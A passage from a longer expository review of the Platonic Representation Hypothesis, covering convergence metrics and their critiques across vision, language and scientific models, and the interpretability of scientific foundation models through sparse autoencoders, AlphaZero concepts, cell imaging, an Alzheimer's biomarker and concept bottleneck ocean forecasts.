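A concept that picks out something real should help any model that has to predict the same kind of data, so separately trained models should tend to form it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a stronger version of this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that neural networks with different objectives, training data and types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the outside world only from shadows on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a model that becomes good enough at either will represent that world.

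### Agreement about neighbors

Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, because the lists may differ in length and their entries have no common order. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each model treats as similar. They took pictures with captions, ran the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and found each item's $k$ nearest neighbors in both. The score is the average overlap:

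$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model A. Here is an invented example with five items and $k=2$:

| Item | Neighbors in the vision model | Neighbors in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, wolf | 1 |
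| Taxi | Bus, dog | Bus, cat | 0.5 |
| Bus | Taxi, cat | Taxi, dog | 0.5 |

The average is 0.8, but neighbors chosen at random would score $k/(n-1) = 0.5$. The set is also so small that a taxi's second neighbor has to be an animal.

The test used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and compared each one's ten nearest neighbors across models ($k=10$). Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, which means fewer than two shared neighbors in ten, while chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with major differences. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks agreed more with each other.

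They supported the hypothesis with a proof for an idealized world. Some models learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. After ideal training, the dot product of two vectors is

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 10% and both together in 2%, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. If every scene produced exactly one picture and one description, these frequencies would be the same in pictures and in text, and both models would end up with the same table of similarities.

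Real captions often leave out details of a photograph, such as a dog's leash. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs a one-to-one match, and that a photograph can't show a belief in free speech. The idea works well for color. The way colors occur together in small photographs gives roughly the same arrangement of colors as language models do, and both arrangements resemble human color perception.

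### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why different models might form similar representations. First, each task a model has to perform rules out some representations, so a model trained on many tasks has fewer left to choose from. Second, if a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may settle on different approximations. Third, large networks could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

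The simplest good description depends on the problem a model faces, which weakens the simplicity argument. In the orbit experiments, transformers with a short history represented forces, while those with a long one represented ellipses. Huh and colleagues also restrict their argument to models that do well on many tasks, and suggest that a specialized system may find its own shortcuts. The hypothesis therefore predicts little about a model such as GraphCast, which only forecasts the weather.

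### Correcting for size and chance

Similarity scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced this to width and depth. Width matters most for measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the models' full tables of similarities between inputs:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar L\rangle}{\lVert \bar K\rVert\,\lVert \bar L\rVert}$$

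where $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the two tables after centering. Random vectors in a very wide layer are nearly perpendicular, so each input is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. Two unrelated wide models then produce tables that look alike. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The best of 900 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 100.

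Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

With $\tau = 0.25$, the correction reduces a raw score of 0.40 to 0.20. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on the distances between neighbors, so Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which inputs are close to each other. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, so their results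 weaken the case for global convergence without refuting it.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbor evidence. They kept the same 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbors among 15 million pictures and captions. The overlap at $k=10$ between the neighbors found by DINOv2, a picture-only model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, both models may match a car to another car because nothing closer exists. With more to choose from, the vision model may find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues concluded that pictures and text share broad categories but not fine structure.

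Two replies followed in the autumn of 2026. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues, by comparing local neighbors with global distances, had changed both the scale and whether distances counted. To compare global relations without distances, it used each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The overlap between trees grew with model capability after correction, much as neighbor overlap did. Agreement weakened at both scales when the lengths of shared links also had to match. When a 10% mismatch in length cut a link's weight to a little over a third, 39% of the local score and 35% of the global score remained.

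The tree result adds less than it seems to, because the measure mostly repeats neighbor overlap with $k=1$. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In the vision–language pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared.

They also found that the correction itself can remove a global trend. When similarity is measured by the best match among many layers, the score expected by chance rises with the effective number of dimensions a model uses, so the correction subtracts more from larger models. In one family of language models, this changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend had the same direction before and after correction. Whether models converge globally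 is therefore still an open question.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the fixed number of neighbors. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, but ten out of 15 million are a far smaller fraction, which makes them harder to match. Overlap stays nearly constant if $k$ grows with the set, as Koepke and colleagues also report. However, Koepke and colleagues found that two models of the *same* data type kept agreeing as the set grew, so a larger set does not by itself eliminate agreement. Vision and language models probably share coarse groupings, such as cars and dogs, but arrange the members of each group differently.

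### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

People produce both pictures and captions, so models of matter are a more relevant test. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some read molecules written as text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. Others take the three-dimensional positions of atoms and predict their energy and the forces between them. The set also included protein models and three general-purpose language models. The researchers ran up to 50,000 structures from each of several datasets through the models and saved the activations of each model's last hidden layer.

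The main measure of agreement, CKNNA, works like CKA but counts only pairs of inputs that are neighbors in both models. Models that read text agreed with models that use atomic positions, and the best scores exceeded the highest that Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language. Agreement between protein models that read sequences and those that use structures was nearly twice as strong as the best agreement between different types of models on small molecules. The models' activations varied in about 5 independent ways for a set of small molecules and about 10 for a varied set of materials, regardless of architecture.

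Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately were also more similar to the best model, Meta's UMA Medium. Part of this trend may come from shared training data. UMA Medium and many of the other models were trained partly on the dataset used for the test, which would tend to make them both more accurate on the test and more similar to each other. The trend also held within single families of models, and shared data is a less likely explanation where the family members had the same training data.

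One exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules well but whose representations had little in common with those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a "local optimum", a good solution that does not generalize, and point out that a more typical model beat it on a broader benchmark. The benchmark result is fair evidence for their interpretation, but they also suggest that a model approaches foundation status only if it is both accurate and similar to other accurate models. Under that standard, an accurate model that represents matter differently could never count as evidence against convergence.

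Results on unfamiliar inputs complicate the idea that agreement between models is a sign of truth. Most of the models that use atomic positions had trained on materials, so Edamadaka and colleagues tested them on larger molecules from a different dataset. To compare the information in two models, they measured how well the closeness of a pair of inputs in one model predicted their closeness in the other. On familiar materials, strong models agreed and each weak model differed in its own way. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models did badly, yet they represented almost the same information, and their representations lacked features important to those molecules.

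High agreement can mean that models fail in the same way, so it supports a shared concept only where the models also predict well. On familiar inputs, two models with the same training data resembled each other more than two with the same architecture, but on unfamiliar inputs, models grouped by architecture.

### The same geometry or the same concepts

Two models can agree perfectly about which inputs are similar and have no matching neurons. Take the earlier example of temperature $T$ and humidity $H$. If one weather model has a neuron for each and another has neurons for $s = T+H$ and $d = T-H$ instead, then for any two places,

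$$(\Delta s)^2 + (\Delta d)^2 = 2\left[(\Delta T)^2 + (\Delta H)^2\right]$$

so every distance in the second model is the same multiple of the distance in the first, and the neighbor overlap is 1. A linear probe could read temperature from either model, but no single neuron in one would match a neuron in the other.

The reverse also happens. Two models may both have features for dogs, snow and the color red, but one may give color more weight, so they will disagree about which pictures are close. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, describe an activation as

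$$h = A\,(z \odot m) + \text{noise}$$

Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which attributes an input has, $m$ sets how strongly the model represents each attribute ($\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry), and the columns of $A$ are the feature directions. If models share only $z$, inputs with many attributes in common will be neighbors in every model, but exact distances will differ between models. This would explain why neighbors match better across models than distances do.

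The researchers trained top-k SAEs on many models and found that the sparse features often agreed more between vision and language models than the raw activations did. Agreement was also higher for common English words than for rare ones, as expected if the noise shrinks with more examples. Both results fit the account, but the scores measure how whole sets of inputs relate, so they don't show that any one feature in a model has a counterpart in another.

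*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for matching units across vision models. The researchers generated 1,600 pictures with one network and compared where in each picture its units and those of other vision models were active. Two units matched if each was among the five whose activity was most similar to the other's. A "Rosetta" unit had a match in every model.

A quick calculation shows why it matters to include several models. If closeness were random, the expected number of matches between two networks with $N_1$ and $N_2$ units would be

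$$N_1 N_2 \times \frac{5}{N_2} \times \frac{5}{N_1} = 25$$

whatever their size. With a generator of 5,000 units and three other models, the expected number of units that match by chance in all three is below 0.001. Matches across several models are therefore very unlikely to be luck, though units for simple properties such as edges could match without much learning. The matched units also included some for faces, which are much harder to compute from pixels. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of matched neurons in an image generator and a caption-trained model at four sizes, and in families of language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

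*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the search from neurons to learned features. It trains one list of features $Z$ that has to rebuild the activations of every model, with a separate decoder $D^{(j)}$ for each:

$$\hat A^{(j)} = Z\,D^{(j)}$$

A feature in $Z$ then has a direction in each model, so researchers can compare what it does across models. The design encourages shared features, so finding some is not surprising. A better test is to compare how well the common list and a separate SAE of the same size reconstruct each model's activations. If the common list does only slightly worse, the models share most of their features. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) adds that most recent methods of this kind assume that one set of hidden variables generated all the data and that training recovers it.

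Matching individual features without building in the assumption can show much less overlap. In the speech experiments described earlier, Whisper and HuBERT shared only about 3% of their last-layer features, while two SAEs trained on HuBERT alone shared about half. The unmatched features may still cover the same sounds in different combinations, as $s$ and $d$ cover temperature and humidity.

A shared feature also need not be a human concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that people may not be able to interpret the features that models converge on.

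### World, data or architecture

Models can agree because the world has a structure that each of them found, because they learned from the same data, or because their designs are alike. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Comparison | Shared world | Shared data | Shared architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different designs, same data | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Same design, independent data | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
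| Different designs, independent data | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Untrained copies of one design | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) concludes that much of the similarity between language models comes from the transformer design. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so training made them less alike. But the untrained models also processed the same text, and random layers preserve much of their input's structure, so the shared input may explain part of the score. Neither explanation works for Huh and colleagues' comparison, in which one model received pixels and the other words. Without training, there would be no reason to expect both models to place dogs near wolves, one using pictures and the other captions.

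Shared data are harder to rule out as an explanation. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that complete independence is unattainable at the scale of current foundation models, and that how to separate shared data from shared world structure is an open question. Even a picture collection and a text collection with no item in common come from people who photograph and write about the same things. Similarly, many materials models learned from energies calculated with the same approximation to quantum mechanics, so they could converge on that approximation, including its errors.

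Some critics deny that agreement between models shows that they represent reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence supports only a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share semantic structure, but objects that the probability distribution Huh and colleagues propose as the endpoint is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. These objections do little to weaken the more modest claim that different models form the same concepts, because a concept such as the ellipse can be shared and useful without describing what the world is ultimately like.

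Proteins come closest to the table's decisive comparison, between models with different designs and independent data. Sequencing machines and X-ray measurements record different things about the same molecules, and the models trained on their data agreed strongly. The two groups of models were not fully separate, though, because two of the structure models, ESM-IF1 and ProteinMPNN, learned to predict a protein's amino acids from its shape, and so had the same target as the sequence models. Models that did little more than sort proteins into families would also agree. Repeating the comparison with only one protein from each family would remove this source of agreement.

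## What this means for interpretability research on non-language models

Researchers developed probes, sparse autoencoders and steering mainly on language models, but all three also work on models of other data, such as single cells. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that amplifying and suppressing a feature for defense against viruses shifted the model's predicted gene activity in opposite directions. Steering a combination of features also moved the predicted state of one type of immune cell, the CD4+ T cell, towards that of another, the CD8+ T cell. Only laboratory experiments could confirm these predictions about cells.

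The tools need less adapting than the ways of interpreting their results.

### Naming features without text

Anyone can read the passages that activate a feature in a language model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, points out that genomics models lack this advantage, because people cannot easily read their DNA inputs or their activations. Researchers therefore rely on databases, experts or language models to name the features.

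*G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* (2026) used a database to find features for the parts of proteins that attach to RNA, comparing each feature's activity inside annotated regions with its activity outside them. The search covered five families of region, so it could not find features for any others.

Experts can recognize patterns that no database lists. Goodfire worked with scientists at the Arc Institute to interpret features of Evo 2, a DNA model, and then compared many of them with standard biological concepts. But experts tend to notice what they were trained to look for, and they cannot inspect tens of thousands of features by hand.

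A language model can describe the features, as GPT-5 did for ESMC, but it learned its biology from the existing literature. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that when a language model predicts a feature's activity from a description it wrote, a low score could mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that the description was bad. The paper separates these possibilities by asking for the description in its own step. It also reports a way to predict which features will be interpretable, which cut the evaluations needed per interpretable feature by a factor of about 4.4. However, this method found only just over half of the interpretable features, and the ones it missed could include the unfamiliar ones that a scientist would most like to see.

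The paper's most useful step for discovery is turning each label into a prediction that could fail. For example, if a feature really marks zinc-binding sites, changing the amino acids it marks should make the protein bind zinc less strongly. An experimenter can test that without deciding whether the label sounds right.

### Averaging over places and times

Activations in a weather or image model belong to particular places, and often to particular times. Analysts have to choose whether to average over these places and times, and the choice affects what they can find.

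If a feature has strength 5 in 10 of an image's 1,024 patches and is inactive in the rest, its average over the image is $5 \times 10/1024 \approx 0.05$, which is easy to miss. Storms may have been easy to miss for the same reason in Kasteleyn and Lucic's nationwide averages of Aurora's activations. Averaging can also help detect a weak effect spread across many patches. If a drug shifts every patch by 0.1 and patches vary randomly by about 1, the shift is too small to see in a single patch. Averaging 1,024 independent patches reduces the random variation to $1/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.03$, and the shift becomes clear.

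Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, which studied models trained on microscope images of cells. They averaged the patches of each image before training their dictionary, then compared each feature's direction with the individual patches to see where in the image the feature applied.

Wittenmayer and colleagues kept patches separate throughout in *CFM*, partly to find out which concepts are special cases or parts of others. They treated concept $i$ as the parent of concept $j$ if $i$ was nearly always active in the patches where $j$ was. If they had applied this test to whole images, "field" could have counted as the parent of "cow", because cows often stand in fields, even though the two concepts rarely share a patch.

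Experiments also provide something that text lacks, which is a control group. The largest differences between cells are often ordinary ones, such as their stage of division, and a dictionary that tries to minimize its error will spend many entries on them. Donhauser and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations $x$ using untreated cells:

$$x' = W(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the untreated cells' average activation and $W$ is a matrix that gives them the same spread in every direction. If untreated cells vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.5 along another, a treatment that shifts both by 1 produces shifts of 0.1 and 2 after rescaling. The dictionary is then more likely to represent the second, which is the unusual one. More biological information survived in the dictionary's reconstructions with this step than without it.

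### Checks from outside the model

Researchers can check what a feature represents more reliably in some scientific models than in language models. If a language model has a feature that seems to represent honesty, they can ask people or another language model whether the name fits, but no instrument measures honesty. With models of physical and biological data, they can use X-rays to see which amino acids touch, test a steered forecast against the equations for a rotating storm, or use experiments where the disabled gene is known.

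These checks can overturn an interpretation that otherwise looks good. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) deleted features of Geneformer and scGPT one at a time and recorded which later features changed. He found 96,892 links between features and classed about 53% as biologically coherent. He compared the results with laboratory experiments that had reduced the expression of genes. The direction of change was right in 56.4% of the comparisons, compared with about 50% from guessing. He concludes, as in his study of regulation, that the models represent co-expression.

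Researchers can usually use a physical law to check a model's output, such as the balance of wind and pressure in the steered GraphCast hurricane, but not to check whether a feature is named correctly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating a mechanism found inside a model as a hypothesis about the world, and testing its predictions independently of the interpretability analysis and, if possible, of the model.

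### A sequence of tests

A workable standard of evidence would start with the cheapest tests:

1. Write down a prediction. Before looking at new data, say which inputs should activate the feature and which similar inputs should not. For a hurricane feature, the similar inputs could be winter storms with equal rotation.
2. Try a simple rule. If a short formula applied to the raw input matches the label as well as the feature does, the match is not evidence that the model learned anything.
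3. Repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with shuffled weights, and train several SAEs on the real one. The match should disappear in the copy and recur across the SAEs.
4. Use new cases that are not close relatives of the old ones, such as other protein families or other storms. Evo 2's prophage feature gave uneven results at this stage, in the *LAMBDA* benchmark.
5. Change the feature within its natural range. State beforehand which outputs should change and which should not, and compare the effect with equal pushes along random directions.
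6. Find or create cases in which the supposed cause and its usual companion come apart, such as a planet that receives a sudden push.
7. Test the claim without the model, through an experiment or a new measurement.

A failure limits the claim, but the feature may still be useful. A feature that a formula can match may still be a convenient measurement. PolarBERT's feature for bright, clean events helped predict errors even though the direction estimate did not depend on it.

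All but the last test need only a computer, so they should usually come before an experiment that takes months. But if laboratory data already exist, as they did for gene silencing, it makes sense to start with them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct attempt to learn something from a model's internals used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful, that another player can learn, and that includes nothing irrelevant.

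For each concept, they searched for a direction $v$ in a layer's activations:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that the concept's constraints hold}$$

Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries favors a direction with few nonzero entries. In the simplest case, the constraints require that positions showing the concept lie further along $v$ than positions that do not. To capture plans, Schut and colleagues also used sequences of moves from AlphaZero's search.

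"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" kept only directions in AlphaZero's activations that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones, and whose concepts another AI agent could learn from example positions. It also checked the method on known strategic themes. Amplifying a theme's direction helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, and the directions that best fitted new positions helped most.

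Four grandmasters then solved puzzles for three or four of the discovered concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for three players and 16 for the fourth. That makes 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it.

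In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward and then retreated it. The bishop's threat provoked Black into advancing a pawn, which weakened the king's defenses and let White sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square. This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another concept did not transfer, and a player who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle missed it in a later one.

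All the players improved, but the study had no control group. They may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Teaching some players with puzzles from unrelated concepts would help test these explanations. The result is good evidence that experts can learn from AlphaZero's choices, and weaker evidence that each direction represents one concept.

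### Rediscovery in images of scenes, fish and cells

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) distinguish between confirming a named concept, as a probe does, and discovering an unnamed one. They tested whether SAEs are suited to discovery by checking whether one could rediscover known categories without the labels.

The study trained SAEs on DINOv3, the image-only model, and compared their features with 150 labeled classes of objects and scenery. For 45% of the classes, the best single feature reached an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Principal components reached that threshold for 8% of classes and a clustering method for 3%, although principal components reconstructed the activations more accurately. On photographs of fish, SAE features reached the threshold for nine of ten body parts.

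Common body parts were easier to rediscover than rare ones. This is a problem for discovery, because unnoticed structures are probably more likely to be rare. Stevens and colleagues say that they have validated an instrument but have not made new biological discoveries. Even with a good instrument, a scientist would have to decide which of the 16,384 features are worth investigating.

The cell images that Donhauser and colleagues studied are closer to a real research problem. Biologists had disabled genes in the cells, and the researchers wanted to know what had changed in the cells' appearance. They measured how well a feature matched a treatment by its selectivity:

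$$\text{selectivity} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{this treatment}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{any other treatment})$$

The model's features did almost as well as 964 measurements that experts designed for CellProfiler, a standard image-analysis program. Each treatment's best score from one set correlated with its best score from the other at 0.71, so the two sets seem to pick up similar patterns.

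One feature matched the loss of genes for adherens junctions, the proteins that hold neighboring cells together. Disabling a gene never works in every cell, and the feature's heatmaps seemed to distinguish the cells where this had failed. An expert examined five images and judged that 31 of the 124 cells looked untreated. The heatmaps were dark for 27 of those 31 cells and bright for all 93 that looked affected.

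This is a promising way to sort cells without labels, but one expert's judgment of five images is a small test. The affected cells were also rounder and more isolated, so the feature may respond to any treatment that makes cells separate. Measuring the disabled protein in each cell would test the feature without relying on the cells' appearance.

The dictionary also lost information about subtler changes. Donhauser and colleagues call the features "clearly incomplete" and do not know whether the cause is the dictionary method, the size of the models, or concepts that the models do not represent as directions.

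### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how interpretability led to a medical hypothesis. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on DNA sequences and the chemical marks that help control genes. Dying cells release DNA fragments into the blood. The company built a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

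Goodfire trained an SAE on the last layer and traced which features the classifier depended on. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier work had linked the disease to changes in the chemical marks.

Goodfire then tested fragment length without the model. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that it selected consistently when it resampled the training data. It fitted a simple classifier to these 11 and tried it on 25 people from a separate study.

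| Information used | AUROC on the separate study | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Chemical marks | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The combined classifier had an AUROC of 0.51 on Parkinson's disease data, which is some evidence that it does not detect brain disease in general.

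The design is good because the final test used an explicit measurement on new people. But the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than the chemical marks. Goodfire also acknowledges that length might reflect how the samples were collected, and that it did no laboratory work to establish a biological mechanism. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* is therefore premature in calling this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

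The researchers could have measured fragment length without Pleiades, and cancer researchers already use fragment length. Interpretability helped the team choose which of many possible signals to test first. Goodfire describes this contribution as a way of prioritizing hypotheses, and the evidence supports that description.

### Building named concepts into the model

Researchers can also decide on the concepts before training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named quantities and then calculates its answer from them, usually with a weighted sum. In *OceanCBM*, Suri, Ringel and Sonnewald (2026) applied this design to the upper layer of the North Atlantic, whose heat content helps drive marine heatwaves. The forecast for the next month is

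$$\hat y = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + w_3c_3 + w_4c_4 + w_f f + b$$

where the four $c_i$ are named quantities. They represent heat exchange at the base of the layer, the change of current with depth (vertical shear), the water's resistance to mixing, and the rate at which the layer deepens. The free concept $f$ has no assigned meaning and can represent whatever the list omits. Training penalized errors in the named quantities and in the forecast:

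$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forecast}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ fell from 0.8 to 0.2 during training, so the network learned the concepts first.

The design reduced accuracy very little. Its forecasts correlated at 0.91–0.92 with the real departures from the monthly average, and an ordinary network scored at most 0.002 higher in any season. Across five training runs from different random starts, the models with a free concept weighted their concepts more consistently than the models without one or the ordinary networks. Some variation remained, which Suri and colleagues take as a sign that their list of concepts is incomplete.

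The drawback is that the channels' names may not be reliable. Predictions of vertical shear had a correlation of only 0.58–0.67 with the real values. In a version without the free concept, the correlation fell to 0.53–0.57, yet the heat forecasts were just as good. The named channels were probably also carrying information that their names did not cover, which researchers call leakage.

The free concept could be doing the same thing on a larger scale. It tended to have a large weight, and it differed from the final forecast mainly along the major currents. Suri and colleagues argue that this difference shows the forecast is not just a copy of the free concept. But elsewhere the two seem to be close, as they would be if the free concept supplied most of the forecast. A more direct test would be to replace the free concept with its average value and measure how much accuracy remained.

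They also used the model to examine a 2012 marine heatwave in the Gulf of Maine. The results pointed to heat from the atmosphere that was trapped near the surface by resistance to mixing. This agrees with earlier studies, so it is a useful check of the model but not a new discovery.

Wittenmayer and colleagues did not have to choose the concepts in advance, because the concept layer in *CFM* is an SAE trained on an existing model. They report that it performed competitively with opaque models at classifying images, outlining objects and writing captions. The design makes the model's decisions easier to follow, but it is not well suited to finding concepts that have no word, because the concept names come from a fixed vocabulary.

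### Is it worth interpreting models after training?

Posner and colleagues hold that interpretability can find only the explanations that training produced, so they want to build explanations in during training. They propose "mechanistic world models", which would make predictions from a library of reusable mechanisms. The orbit experiments lend some support to their view. However, the proposal is still a blueprint, and OceanCBM shows that a named channel can contain more than its name implies.

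Interpreting an existing model avoids the cost of training a new one, and the same SAE can support many investigations. Barez and colleagues describe interpretability as a way to learn from a model as well as to audit it. Researchers can learn from a model even if it doesn't contain a true mechanism. A regularity that nobody had noticed can be worth testing before its cause is known, as with fragment length in Alzheimer's disease.

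The two approaches also depend on each other. A designer can build in only concepts that people have already named. OceanCBM's free concept could capture something new, but Suri and colleagues say its physical meaning is an open question. Answering it would require interpreting the concept after training.

Interpreting a model is most likely to be useful when the model predicts something better than existing methods. AlphaZero was a good candidate because it plays better chess than any person. Single-cell models are a poor candidate for learning how genes respond to interventions, because simpler methods have predicted those responses just as well. Researchers should compare a model with the best simple method first, because that takes much less work than interpreting thousands of the model's features.
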